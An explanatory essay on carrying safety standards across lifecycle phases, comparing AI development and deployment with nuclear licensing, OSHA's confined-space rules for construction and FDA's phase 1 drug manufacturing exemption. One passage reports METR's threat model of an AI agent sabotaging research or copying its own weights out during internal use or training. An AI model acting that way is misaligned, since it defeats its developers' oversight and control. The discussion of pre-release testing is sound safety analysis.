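# Whether safety standards written for one lifecycle phase can carry into another for AI systems

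## Lifecycle phases, safety standards and what it means for one to carry over

A safety standard is a rule, legal or voluntary, that states how safe something must be or what people must do to make it so. Many standards apply to only one lifecycle phase, a period in a system's existence with its own activities and hazards. For example, a scaffolding rule applies to the contractor while a factory is being built, and a rule on control room staffing applies once the factory is running. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems also go through phases. A company designs and trains a model, tests it, uses it internally, releases it, changes it and eventually withdraws it.

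Carrying a standard over means applying it, in whole, in part or in adapted form, to a lifecycle phase it was not written for. A standard can carry forward, as when a rule for building a system is also applied to operating it, or backward, as when a rule for operating a system is also applied to building it.

Some drafters avoid the problem by writing for several phases at once. According to *AI Act Documents*, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to judging whether a model's risks are acceptable and to using that one judgement to decide whether to continue its development, marketing and use. But the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers models that pose systemic risk and not AI systems, the finished products that companies build around a model.

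### The phases of an AI system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes six stages in developing a general-purpose AI system. Dividing the process into eight phases makes it easier to compare rules.

In the design phase, the developer's researchers decide what to build and work with data workers to collect, clean and filter the text, images or sound the model will learn from. In pre-training, engineers feed this material to the model for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm adjusts the model's weights. These are the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network and make up the trained model. The same developer, or another company building on its work, then carries out post-training. This includes further training on chosen examples, such as a large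 collection of radiological images, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model acts, people or a program score what it does, and an algorithm adjusts it towards higher-scoring behaviour. In testing, the developer's staff and sometimes outside evaluators measure what the model can do and try to get round its safeguards. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them.

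All of this is development, which covers everything a company does to make a system before anyone puts it to practical use. Next is internal use, or internal deployment, when the company's own employees use the model for practical work. On release, or external deployment, the company makes the model available to outsiders, either through a website or programming interface it controls or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. In modification, the company trains the model further or connects it to new tools and databases, often in response to problems users have had. People who have downloaded the weights can also modify the model themselves. In withdrawal, the company takes a version out of service, goes back to an earlier one or archives the model.

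These phases overlap, and developers repeat parts of the sequence many times. Withdrawal gets little attention. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists nineteen steps, the last of them archival and decommissioning, but groups them into five broad phases that end with deployment. The six stages in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* end with monitoring and updates. Fully withdrawing a model with published weights may be impossible because nobody can recall the copies.

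*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses "deployment" both for giving a system to users and for applying it to real-world tasks, so the term covers internal use as well as release. A rule that binds "before deployment" can therefore take effect at two quite different times, depending on which meaning its drafters intended.

### The phases of an industrial plant

Nuclear power has an explicit set of phases to compare with these. *Decommissioning of Facilities*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes safety standards for its member states, lists six major stages: siting, design, construction, commissioning, operation and decommissioning. The IAEA's *Security during the Lifetime of a Nuclear Facility* lists eight, adding planning at the start and cessation of operation (shutdown) between operation and decommissioning.

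Apart from the choice of site, the sequence would apply to most large plants. A design organisation designs the plant. Contractors and manufacturers make the components, erect the buildings and install the equipment. In commissioning, the operator's staff, often with contractors and suppliers, make the finished systems operational and check them against the design. The regulator reviews the commissioning programme, and according to the agency's *Commissioning of fuel cycle facilities*, the facility can count as ready for service only after that programme is successfully completed. The operator then runs the plant and eventually shuts it down. The operator also carries out decommissioning, the administrative and technical work that allows the regulator to lift some or all of its controls.

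According to the IAEA's *Licensing Process for the Construction, Commissioning and Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), a single organisation, the licensee, has the prime responsibility for safety through all these stages and cannot delegate it. Contractors also have duties, but these do not relieve the licensee of its own. The regulator can also set hold points, at which work stops until the regulator allows it to continue.

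Training an AI model roughly corresponds to constructing a reactor, testing to commissioning, and release to the start of operation. The comparison is useful, but it misses an important difference during training. A model in reinforcement learning is already acting, because it learns by acting, while a reactor under construction contains no fuel and cannot run.

### Five parts of a standard

Whether a standard "carries over" is hard to answer in one word, because a standard is several things at once. It can be taken apart into five:

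- the safety goal, meaning the harm to prevent and how far to prevent it;
- the trigger, meaning the event or finding at which the standard begins to bind;
- the party responsible for meeting it;
- the required measures;
- the accepted evidence, meaning what that party must show in order to satisfy a regulator, a board or an auditor.

This division comes from no statute or standards body. It is a tool for comparing cases from industries that share little vocabulary.

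When fresh fuel arrives at a new nuclear plant, the IAEA's goal is to protect people from radiation. The trigger is the delivery, which the agency describes as "a significant change in risk" because the radiation risks on the site are limited until then. The licensee is responsible for the measures, which are safe handling and storage and emergency arrangements. As evidence, it must demonstrate to the regulator that these are adequate before the fuel may enter.

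The goal of that standard still applies during construction, since builders use some radioactive sources and the regulator checks the arrangements that protect workers and the public from them, but the fuel-storage measures do not, because there is no fuel to store. Other measures carry over in full. Licensees follow the same procedures for controlling modifications during construction, commissioning and operation, although the evidence that the plant matches its design changes. Before fuel loading, that evidence comes from tests of pumps, valves and circuits. Afterwards, it comes from the reactor's behaviour, first at low power and then in steps up to full power.

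AI developers often use capability thresholds as triggers. These are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards, and they are not confined to one lifecycle phase. A model could cross a threshold halfway through training, although the developer will know only if someone is testing it at the time.

Almost every industry discussed below uses safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Buhl and colleagues took this definition from older safety-critical industries and applied it to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at their time. They divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

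Scope is the part of a safety case that makes it awkward to carry into another phase. In a sketch of a safety case for an imaginary frontier model, Buhl and colleagues set the objective as a probability below one in ten million per year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. They argue that the model lacks the ability to do such harm. The scope covers a model that anyone with a free account can use through an interface, while another AI system monitors for misuse. It also allows a margin for later gains in ability, including gains from further training with a tenth of the computing power used in pre-training. Once the model's abilities exceed that margin, the developer must write a new case.

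The number in that objective could apply unchanged to a training run, but the argument could not, because it concerns a model whose abilities the developer has already measured and whose access it has already fixed. Buhl and colleagues want developers to start building the safety case during development and to keep updating it after release. They mention that a safety case could also inform the decision to begin a training run, but whether training should require one is in dispute. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, and that critics say such cases give false assurance, although most practitioners consider them effective.

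### Grounds for and against a transfer

People who write a safety standard make assumptions about the phase it covers, such as who is present, what already exists and what staff can still change. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes how such context is lost when an AI system moves from one phase to the next. Assumptions made when the problem was framed may no longer be visible at deployment, and the people who framed it may be unable to make sense of later failures. A standard can lose its context in the same way, so applying it to another phase needs separate justification.

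The simplest defence of carrying a standard over is that the same hazard is present in both phases. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, makes this argument in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. A capable AI agent might sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company's computers during internal use, or even during training, and a test just before release would come too late to catch it. METR points out that society already requires strong security from researchers who study dangerous pathogens, and from developers of nuclear technology, long before anyone deploys the results. This argument supports carrying over the standard's goal, and probably an earlier trigger, but it doesn't show which measures would work in the earlier phase.

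A different defence rests on latent defects, faults that arise in one phase and do harm only in a later one. The IAEA uses it to explain why construction needs strict control even before there is nuclear material on the site: "commissioning cannot test all aspects of the design". Major changes also become much harder once the structures are standing. The strength of the argument depends on how good the later tests are. If they caught every fault, builders could work as they liked and repair what the tests found. Tests of AI systems fall well short of that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", in which test results before deployment do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world.

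Exposure is how many people or assets a hazard can reach, and for how long. If it is equal or greater in the new phase, anyone who wants to drop the rule there needs to justify doing so, because the rule was already worth its burden at the same or lower exposure. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems, far more than could take part in testing one. But greater exposure shows only that the rule would not be excessive, and the required measure may still fail in the new setting.

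Safety measures, and much of the evidence for them, can carry over when the same safeguard works in both phases. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous inputs and outputs sits in the software around a model and works the same way whether the user is an employee or a customer. However, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes defence-in-depth, in which developers combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of any one does limited damage. A safeguard that was adequate as one of several layers may be inadequate in a phase where it is the only one.

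The most decisive objection to carrying a safety measure into another phase is that the measure would have nothing to apply to there, as with fuel storage on a site without fuel. This objection rules out the measure but does not affect its goal.

Much smaller exposure in one phase is a weaker objection to carrying a standard over, because the difference is one of degree. Nuclear regulators handle such differences through a "graded approach", matching the depth of review and inspection to an activity's radiation risk, so a small hazard gets a lighter version of the rule. Exposure must also include everyone the harm could reach, which may be far more than the dozen people in a laboratory if the harm can spread outside it.

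A rule can also prevent the testing that makes a system safer. Operators don't want sudden reactor shutdowns in ordinary service, but during commissioning, staff deliberately trigger them at selected power levels to check that the plant responds as designed. A ban on triggering shutdowns would be sensible during operation but harmful if applied during commissioning.

### Two rules for a chatbot

Suppose a company offers a chatbot to the public under two rules. The company must keep the model's weights secure, and the chatbot must refuse to help build weapons. The company is now training a successor and has to decide whether both rules apply to its training.

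| Part of the standard | Securing the weights | Refusing dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | Carries over: a thief can misuse a stolen model whether or not the company has released it | Carries over: nobody should get help with a weapon from the new model either |
| Trigger | Moves forward in time, to the point where there is a model worth stealing | Has no counterpart: the rule starts with the first outside user, and there is none |
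| Party responsible | The developer, as before | The developer, as before |
| Required measures | Carry over: limits on access, protected hardware | Drop out; limits on who may query the model can take their place |
| Accepted evidence | Carries over: security audits, attempted break-ins | Changes from refusal rates on test questions to records of who had access |

Securing a model's weights serves a purpose as soon as the model is worth stealing, which may be well before pre-training ends. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the European code requires providers to protect their models against unauthorised release, access and theft throughout the lifecycle. But if a provider publishes the weights, there is nothing left to steal, so securing them no longer serves a purpose after release.

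Refusal as a safety measure is meant for outside users and a model that has already learned to refuse. After pre-training, a base model has not yet learned to do so. In post-training, the developer teaches it to refuse, partly by giving it dangerous requests and penalising the answers that comply, so a rule against any harmful answer would prohibit this training. By the time the model is used internally, it has been trained and the measure works, but the users are employees, some of whom may have a legitimate reason to study what the model would otherwise say.

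The refusal rule does the most damage during testing if the company applies it without exceptions. Evaluators need to know what the model could contribute to a weapon, so they may need a version that answers. If the version they tested always refused, they would learn how well it refuses but very little about what a user could extract by rewording the request or breaking it into smaller steps.

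## Confined-space rules: from factories to construction sites in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal agency for workplace safety, spent more than two decades deciding how much of a rule for running workplaces should also apply to building them. The rule covers confined spaces, such as tanks, manholes and crawl spaces. OSHA counts a space as confined if a worker can fit inside it, getting in or out is difficult, and it is not designed for people to stay in continuously. Workers inside risk suffocation, electrocution and explosions, and they may be unable to get out in time.

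### From the 1980 notice to the 2015 rule

In 1979 OSHA adopted a single provision on confined spaces in construction, which required employers to teach workers about the hazards, the precautions and the protective equipment. According to *Confined Spaces in Construction* (2015), the notice containing OSHA's final construction rule and the reasons for it, the agency considered going further in March 1980. It published 31 questions about construction and received 75 comments, but took no further action. Instead, in January 1993 it issued a detailed rule (29 CFR 1910.146) for "general industry", its term for factories and most other workplaces that are not building sites.

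The 1993 rule expressly excluded construction. According to OSHA's *Confined Spaces* (1996), a training outline for the building trades, construction still had no comparable rule. Workers entering a tank for maintenance therefore had far more protection than those entering it during construction.

The United Steelworkers of America challenged the 1993 rule in court, as did two associations of gas and electricity companies. According to OSHA (1998), the union objected, among other things, that the provision on off-site rescue services was vague and ineffective and that workers had no right to observe the testing of a space. In its settlement with the union, OSHA agreed to propose a rule for construction too.

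The proposal took another fourteen years. In 1994 OSHA's advisory committee on construction concluded that the factory rule did not meet the industry's needs. Builders often hadn't identified the confined spaces on a site before work began, conditions changed quickly, and many subcontractors worked side by side. The committee wrote its own draft, but OSHA found it too hard for small employers to follow and too weak on sewer work.

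In November 2007 OSHA finally proposed a rule that sorted confined spaces into four classes. In an isolated-hazard space, the employer had sealed off every danger, and in a controlled-atmosphere space, ventilation kept the air safe. Permit-required spaces included those where ventilation could not keep the air safe. According to EHS Today's *OSHA Seeks Comments on Confined Space Rule*, the fourth class covered spaces such as sewers, which connect to a larger space that the employer cannot seal off and from which a sudden release could overwhelm any protection.

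Contractors objected to the role of the "controlling contractor", the employer with overall responsibility for construction on the site. Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA's Construction Confined Spaces Rule* (2009) reported that opponents rejected the premise that OSHA could cite this employer for hazards to a subcontractor's workers. Contractors also objected to the four-way scheme, which the contractors' association AGC (2015) called "very confusing". A clear majority of commenters wanted something closer to the 1993 rule, and many pointed out that construction employers were already following it.

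After objections, OSHA dropped its proposed classes of confined spaces but still assigned specific duties to the controlling contractor. The final rule (29 CFR 1926 Subpart AA), which took effect on August 3, 2015, has the structure, language and most of the requirements of the 1993 rule.

OSHA returned to the older model mainly to reduce confusion, and hazards had little to do with it. The agency thought the duties in its proposal were much the same as those in the 1993 rule, and blamed the confusion on the proposal's detail and unfamiliar structure. Employers knew the older rule, and some worked in both general industry and construction. Familiarity is a good reason to keep a standard's wording and layout when applying it to another phase, but it doesn't show that the measures will be adequate there. OSHA was convinced that the 1993 rule's measures would be inadequate for construction,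 so it refused to extend the rule to building sites unchanged.

### What carried over

OSHA mainly carried over the permit system. It applies to a "permit space", a confined space with a serious hazard, such as dangerous air, loose material that could bury someone, or inward-tapering walls that could trap them. The employer must either keep workers out or run a written permit programme. Before anyone enters, the employer assesses the conditions and writes a permit that lists the safety measures and the people allowed in. An entry supervisor checks that conditions are acceptable, authorises the entry and can end it. An attendant stays outside and keeps track of the people inside. If a confined space has no such hazard, the employer only has to reassess it when something changes.

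OSHA also kept the numerical limits. Under both rules, air is hazardous once flammable gas or vapour reaches 10% of the lowest concentration that can ignite. Some commenters wanted 20%, the limit in OSHA's rule for excavations, which are also construction work. Others wanted the ceiling for oxygen lowered from 23.5% to 22%, the figure in the rules for maritime work. OSHA rejected both requests, mainly because nobody had supplied data to support a change. In effect, it treated the existing numbers as correct for construction until someone showed otherwise.

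Most of OSHA's earlier letters on the meaning of "confined space" carried over as well. An elevator pit can be one, for example, but a chest freezer 30 inches deep is not, because a person can stand up to get out. OSHA did not keep a 1993 letter advising that a worker who put only an arm into a water pipe had not entered it. OSHA argued that people on a building site are more likely to end up inside a space by accident. A worker who leans into a newly formed space may be overcome by fumes and fall in. Under the construction rule, entry therefore begins as soon as any part of the body crosses the opening.

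### What OSHA changed

OSHA adapted the rule mainly because building sites are "continually evolving, with the number and characteristics of confined spaces changing as work progresses". *Confined Spaces Litigation Settlement* (McKenzie, 2016), a memorandum on house building from OSHA's construction directorate, gives the example of an attic. Without drywall, the attic is not a confined space, because nothing restricts the way in or out, but it may become one when a contractor puts the drywall up. Similarly, a new sewer may be harmless until workers connect it to an existing one. A list of confined spaces made at the start of a job can therefore be wrong a few weeks later.

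The 1993 rule does not specify who must look for these spaces. The construction rule gives the task to a "competent person", someone who can recognise existing and predictable hazards and has the authority to deal with them promptly. This person must re-evaluate a space if changes in its use or layout could make it more dangerous. Commenters had asked for the role, which was already common in OSHA's other construction rules. The competent person does not always have to inspect every room. For example, a builder putting up many houses to the same plan can rely on what the competent person reliably knows about that plan.

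The party responsible changed most of the five parts of a standard. The 1993 rule mostly refers to "the employer", but a building site may have a dozen employers, and one firm's work can endanger another's workers. OSHA's FAQ *Confined Spaces in Construction* (2016) gives the example of a generator running near the entrance of a space and filling it with carbon monoxide. The construction rule makes the controlling contractor the main point of contact. The owner or manager of the property must tell this contractor what it knows about permit spaces, and the contractor passes the information to the employers whose workers will enter. Those employers report back on any hazards they find. The contractor must also make sure that firms working outside a space do not create hazards inside it.

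Rescue was another concern. In OSHA's *Press Teleconference on Confined Spaces in Construction* (2015), David Michaels, then OSHA's head, described two deaths the year before in Georgetown, Idaho. A man applying sealant in a manhole passed out from the fumes, and his uncle, the site superintendent, went in to save him and was overcome too. Emergency medical technicians arrived about 45 minutes after the first man lost consciousness. The new rule explicitly requires employers to arrange for rescue before anyone enters a permit space. The rescuers don't have to wait on site, but an employer who relies on the local emergency service must arrange for the service to notify them whenever it will be unavailable.

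Some changes had little to do with construction. The 2015 rule requires continuous air monitoring wherever possible and allows periodic checks only where no continuous instrument exists. Michaels explained that the technology had become readily available for most hazards. Employers must also watch continuously for anything that could engulf a worker, for example by placing a sensor or a lookout upstream of a crew in a storm sewer to warn of a flash flood. Better instruments would be just as useful in a factory, but OSHA changed only the construction rule, so the adapted standard is stricter than the original in this respect.

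The construction rule also clarified how employers may deal with physical hazards. Read literally, the 1993 rule required them to eliminate every physical hazard before workers could enter without a full permit. For years, though, OSHA had also accepted isolation, which means keeping the hazard away from the worker, for instance by locking off a machine's power. The construction rule states explicitly that isolation is enough. Michaels pointed out that covering something people could trip over may be easier than cutting it out and reinstalling it afterwards.

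Builders can also do the work before a space becomes confined, which the operator of a finished plant usually cannot. OSHA refused home builders' request to exempt attics, crawl spaces and basements, citing several deaths in crawl spaces under houses, mostly from electrical hazards. But it suggested that builders could insulate an attic floor before putting up the ceiling beneath it, or finish the work in a future crawl space before building over it. If workers never have to enter a confined space, they need no permit, attendant or rescue plan.

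OSHA left excavation, tunnelling and diving out of the confined-space rule because it had already written rules for the hazards of those jobs. The tunnelling exception applies only while a tunnel is being built, so a crew laying cable in an existing sewer tunnel must follow the confined-space rule. A crew laying the same cable during construction follows the tunnelling rule, because otherwise people working side by side on one project would have been under different requirements.

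### The expected benefit

OSHA forecast that the rule would prevent about 780 serious injuries and five deaths a year. Its baseline was an estimated six deaths and 812 injuries a year, though the same notice elsewhere gives 900 injuries. After reviewing reports of past incidents, it concluded that full compliance would prevent 96% of them. It valued the benefit at $93.6 million a year, against costs of about $60.3 million. The largest cost, about $12.4 million, was for evaluating and classifying spaces and exchanging information about them.

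These figures date from before the rule took effect and assume that every employer obeys it. There were so few deaths a year before the rule that anything short of the near-total drop OSHA predicted would take many years to show up clearly in the death records. The headline forecast also does not separate the lives saved by the permit system from those saved by the changes made for construction, so it offers little help in judging whether the 1993 rule would have worked almost as well unchanged.

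### Maintenance or construction

Because there are two rules, someone has to decide which one covers a job. When workers enter a boiler in an operating plant, the general-industry rule applies if they are there to maintain it, and the construction rule applies if they are there to do construction work, even though the plant was finished years ago. OSHA's regulations define construction to include "alteration, and/or repair", but they don't define maintenance.

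OSHA's *Distinguishing construction from maintenance* (2003), a letter to a Pittsburgh contractor, explains how the agency tells the two apart. OSHA considers whether the work keeps something in its existing state or improves it, and how large and complex the job is. The examples below come from that letter and from McKenzie.

| Job | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing one utility pole with an identical pole | Maintenance | Like-for-like replacement |
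| Replacing it with an improved pole | Construction | Improvement |
| Replacing a decayed steel beam in a building with an identical beam | Construction | Scale and complexity |
| Replacing a section of limestone cladding | Construction | Complexity, even if the job is small |
| Replacing part of an attic's heating or cooling unit in kind | Maintenance | Like-for-like replacement |
| Upgrading that unit | Construction | Improvement |

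The contractor had asked about replacing steel tanks and their supports in a steel mill. OSHA classified the work as construction because the tanks had already failed, replacing them whole would take a great deal of time and material, and the job would disrupt a large part of the system they belonged to. The classification did not depend on whether the mill used its own employees or an outside firm, or on whether the work took place during a scheduled maintenance shutdown.

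JD Supra's *OSHA Update*, published before the 2015 rule, explained that entering a confined space for maintenance required the full permit system, while entering one for construction required only minimal training. The classification could therefore give workers more protection during a small repair inside a tank than during a major rebuild. The 2015 rule closed most of that gap, and a wrong classification now does less harm because the two rules are so similar.

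An AI rule that treated repairs to a released model as operation and improvements as development would be just as hard to apply, because one round of further training can both repair a model and improve it.

Some commenters asked OSHA to let construction employers choose which of the two rules to follow. OSHA refused, because employers could then avoid the procedures it had added for building sites. But it agreed that when maintenance and construction happen at the same time in the same space, an employer who meets the construction rule satisfies both.

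## Drug manufacturing rules and the first trials in humans

OSHA started with almost no confined-space rule for construction and eventually adapted one from factories. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead started by applying its rules for commercial drug production to experimental drugs in 1978. Thirty years later, it exempted most drugs in their first human trials from the detailed requirements but kept the legal duty behind them.

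### Good manufacturing practice and clinical trials

Under US law, a drug counts as "adulterated" if its maker does not follow "current good manufacturing practice", which is meant to ensure that the drug is safe and has the identity, strength, quality and purity that its maker claims. FDA regulations, rather than the statute, specify what good practice involves. The main ones are 21 CFR part 210, which covers scope and definitions, and part 211, which contains the minimum requirements for finished drugs. Under part 210, breaking any one of these requirements makes a drug adulterated (eCFR, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacturing, Processing, Packing, or Holding of Drugs*). FDA does not also have to show that the drug is harmful.

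Before testing a new drug on people, the sponsor (the company or researcher responsible for the trial) normally applies to the FDA. In a phase 1 trial, people take the drug for the first time, and researchers study its basic safety and how it behaves in the body. These trials generally have no more than 80 subjects. Phases 2 and 3 involve many more people and also test whether the drug works. During those phases, some patients may also receive the drug as treatment. For a new drug, all three phases are part of development.

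### From the 1978 rules to the 2008 exemption

When FDA issued the regulations in 1978, its commissioner stated in the preamble that they covered drugs "still in investigational stages". The commissioner reasoned that makers had to document and control their process during development so that they could make the same product again for further testing and eventually for sale. This is close to the latent-defect argument, because a sponsor who cannot make the same drug twice may discover the problem only in a later trial. The commissioner was also considering separate rules for drugs in research, but FDA never issued any. Its 1991 guidance on experimental drugs did not clearly address small or laboratory-scale batches.

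In January 2006 FDA tried to exempt most phase 1 drugs from part 211 through a direct final rule, a shortcut for changes that an agency expects to draw no significant adverse comment. FDA called the change noncontroversial in *Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulation and Investigational New Drugs* (2006), but it received about 14 comments, several of them significant and adverse, and withdrew the rule in May.

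FDA had published an identical proposal alongside the direct final rule as a fallback, so it could answer the comments and continue the rulemaking. The final rule, FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice and Investigational New Drugs* (2008), appeared in July and took effect that September. The exemption covers vaccines, gene therapies and placebos, but not medical devices, which have their own rules. Makers of new active ingredients were already exempt from part 211.

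### Why FDA withdrew the detailed rules

FDA's first reason was that a phase 1 trial exposes few people to the drug. It argued that making drugs for such a trial raises different issues from making them for larger trials or for sale. A small trial limits how many people a bad batch can hurt, but not how badly it hurts each of them. The argument would be weaker for an AI model that might act outside its test environment.

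FDA also argued that many part 211 requirements serve little or no purpose in small-batch production. Its examples included rotating the stock of containers, keeping packaging and production areas separate, and fully validating the manufacturing process, which means showing that it reliably gives the same result. A laboratory that fills one small batch has hardly any stock to rotate and too little experience with the process to validate it fully. The argument is less convincing for keeping areas separate, because mix-ups and contamination can happen in a small laboratory too. FDA itself warned that earlier or concurrent research could contaminate drugs made in laboratories not designed for manufacturing.

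Finally, FDA would keep most of its control. The statute would still require Phase 1 drugs to be made under good manufacturing practice. Sponsors would still have to describe the drug's composition, manufacture and controls in the trial application. If the application revealed an unreasonable and significant risk to subjects, or contained too little information to assess the risk, FDA could put the trial on hold. It could also terminate the application, seize the drug or seek to stop its production.

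In place of part 211, FDA issued the guidance *CGMP for Phase 1 Investigational Drugs* (2008). It recommends that makers first look for hazards in their premises, equipment, materials and staff, and then choose controls to deal with them. The table compares some commercial practices with what FDA recommends for phase 1.

| Commercial practice | Recommended for phase 1 |
|---|---|
| Fully validated process | Records detailed enough to repeat the process, with reasons for any changes |
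| Separate quality control unit | A written quality control plan; in very small operations, the person who makes a batch may also release it, with periodic review by someone else |
| Separate production and packaging areas | Shared rooms allowed, with cleaning and procedures to prevent mix-ups |
| Complete acceptance criteria for each batch | Some criteria may still be unknown, but makers should set and meet limits for known safety concerns |
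| Sterility controls for sterile drugs | Largely retained, including a trial run with bacterial growth medium and sterility results before release |

FDA kept sterility controls because an injection contaminated with bacteria is as dangerous to a trial subject as to a patient taking a marketed drug. It relaxed even this requirement for products with a short shelf life, such as some cell therapies, which makers may have to release after rapid tests while the full sterility result is pending.

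The safety goal and the responsible party therefore stayed the same in phase 1. If a sponsor hires a contractor to make the drug, both are responsible for good manufacturing practice. The measures became more flexible, and the information in the trial application became the main evidence.

### Objections to the exemption

Several commenters feared that subjects would have less protection. One pointed out that the detailed regulations guard against mix-ups and contamination with bacteria, penicillin or industrial cleaning agents. FDA replied that the exemption added no risk and that its recommendations protected subjects as well or better. This is hard to reconcile with its expectation that some manufacturers would test fewer components and products. Dropping a test adds no risk only if the test would never have caught anything important, and FDA offered no data on that. When a commenter complained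 that FDA was relying on assumptions instead of inspection results or reports of adverse events, it cited its knowledge and experience. That reply makes the exemption plausible but does not show that it adds no risk.

Other commenters objected that nobody can enforce guidance. FDA agreed, but pointed out that it could still enforce the statute. The statutory duty is harder to apply without the regulations, however. If a commercial manufacturer breaks a requirement in part 211, FDA can cite that requirement, but with an exempt drug it first has to establish what good practice would have been. Some commenters therefore wanted FDA to write binding rules for phase 1, or to keep the relevant sections of part 211. FDA answered that manufacturing processes vary too much for one list of sections to suit them all. This is a good reason not to apply all of part 211, but a weaker one to have no specific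 binding rules, since measures such as keeping a sample of each batch would suit most products.

FDA's power to halt a trial is a better answer to the enforcement objection. One commenter thought FDA would use it only after people had been injured, but the agency replied that it typically evaluates the safety information before a trial begins. That review can catch problems that are visible in an application, such as an unsuitable process or missing tests, but not a batch that becomes contaminated later.

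One comment said that FDA also lacked the staff to monitor phase 1 manufacturing. The agency replied that its ability to monitor would not change, which did not address staffing. It also acknowledged that it kept no database of the facilities making these drugs, although each application names the facility. But a shortage of inspectors is not a strong argument for keeping part 211, because inspectors who rarely visit will miss breaches of a detailed rule as well as breaches of a general duty.

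One commenter warned that if makers could not reproduce their drugs, trial results would be meaningless and new treatments would arrive later. Much the same concern had led FDA to include experimental drugs in 1978. FDA's direct reply was only that it did not believe the exemption would cause delays. The guidance answers the concern more fully by recommending that makers keep records that would let them repeat the process and samples that staff can analyse later. It calls careful control and recording critical for biological products, where small changes in manufacturing can have effects that are hard to predict. A maker who follows this advice should be able to reproduce the drug, and sponsors who hope to reach phase 2 have their own reasons to follow it. But the advice is not binding, and financially weak companies may be tempted to skip some of it.

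The most serious objection concerned harm to people in earlier trials. A commenter cited one death each in trials at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Pennsylvania, and six cases of major organ failure in a trial in England. FDA replied that investigations had found no evidence that manufacturing caused any of these injuries. It added that neither the English nor the Johns Hopkins trial had been submitted to it for review, and that nothing in the new rule would have changed the outcome of any of the three trials.

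Going by FDA's account of the investigations, the reply answers the specific charge, because these cases give no reason to think that part 211 would have saved anyone. But they do not show that phase 1 manufacturing is safe under lighter rules, because three trials are far too few to tell how often manufacturing faults occur. They also show a limit in FDA's defence of the exemption, which relied heavily on the agency's review of trial applications. FDA had done no such review in two of the three cases.

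Some commenters doubted that the exemption would save much, since a maker who hoped to use the same material in phase 2 would follow part 211 anyway. FDA agreed that some would. It estimated that the rule would affect about 425 of the roughly 1,410 applications it received each year. Large manufacturers would save $220,800 a year on written procedures and validation, while laboratories and chemical manufacturers would spend an extra $227,700 writing procedures and training staff. On those figures, the exemption costs slightly more than it saves, but FDA did not include savings from testing fewer components, and each test can cost between $50 and $1,200. The case for the exemption therefore depends much more on whether the requirements suit phase 1 production than on the savings FDA could measure.

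### When the full standard returns

Once the sponsor has made a drug available for a phase 2 or phase 3 trial, or someone has lawfully marketed it, part 211 applies even to the drug used in a new phase 1 trial, however small or short the trial is. Suppose 20 volunteers take a new drug in its first trial. The maker is exempt from part 211 for that trial, but not for another 20-volunteer phase 1 trial that the sponsor runs after making the drug available for phase 2.

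The number of volunteers is the same in both trials, so exposure within the trial cannot explain the difference. FDA reasoned instead that making a drug available for phase 2 shows that the sponsor intends to expose more people to it, and that production by then is closer to commercial scale. FDA also said that the maker has already produced the drug under part 211 and should use what it has learned. This last reason is the strongest, because the objection that the detailed measures do not fit mostly no longer applies.

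A commenter asked whether it was ethical to give some phase 1 subjects drugs made to a different standard. FDA replied that the exemption from part 211 does not make a drug unsafe, because its maker must still follow good manufacturing practice. Different measures can give equal protection, but this reply also depends on FDA's unproven claim that the exemption adds no risk.

The trigger is practical because it depends on an event that the sponsor controls and FDA can identify, so no one has to judge whether the drug has become more dangerous. Sponsors can still use data from an exempt phase 1 trial to support later trials, but they can use leftover drug in phase 2 only if it was made in compliance with part 211.

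One supporter of the exemption wanted FDA to go further and create a scale of requirements that tighten from phase 1 to approval. FDA did not write such a scale into the rule, but it treats cell and gene therapies in a similar way. According to FDA's *Chemistry, Manufacturing, and Controls Flexibilities for Developing Human Cellular and Gene Therapy* (2026), the agency may accept fairly permissive criteria for releasing early batches if they do not compromise safety. Before phase 2 or 3, the maker must define acceptance criteria for its release tests. FDA does not expect the maker to validate the process while the product is still experimental, but does expect validation data in the licence application. The duty to make a safe product applies throughout, while the detailed requirements increase as more people receive the product and the maker learns more about the process.

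### Changes since 2008

The wording of the exemption had not changed as of August 2026, according to eCFR, and FDA's *Phase 1 IND Guidance Documents* still lists the 2008 guidance as final. However, FDA's draft guidance from December 2021 would limit the exemption to the first batch of certain therapies made of short strands of genetic material and tailored to one or two patients, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Limits GMP Exemption For 'N of 1' Investigational New Drugs*. The number of people exposed cannot explain this limit, although further batches may mean longer treatment.

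In January 2026 FDA announced a "flexible approach" to making cell and gene therapies and stated that makers need not comply with part 211 before they manufacture a product for phase 2 or 3. The law firm Covington's *FDA Announces a Flexible Approach on Chemistry, Manufacturing, and Control* (2026) found that the announcement largely reflected existing policy. The guidance that followed in May added that the exemption generally applies to studies of basic safety rather than efficacy, so a first human trial that is also designed to show whether the treatment works may not qualify.

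In 2026 the FDA clarified how little manufacturing data sponsors need to submit before a first human trial, as part of a government initiative to speed up clinical research. The FDA said companies had been submitting more than necessary and could save 6 to 12 months by providing only what this stage requires. For a small-molecule drug, the FDA's *Regulatory Flexibilities and Clarifications* sets the minimum description of the active ingredient as its name, structure and general properties. Sponsors generally do not need to include comprehensive characterisation by several methods.

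Subjects are no worse off if the omitted data would not have helped reviewers spot a danger. But in 2008 FDA answered its critics partly by promising to thoroughly review the manufacturing information in each application. When reviewers have less information, subjects depend more on how well manufacturers follow good practice on their own.

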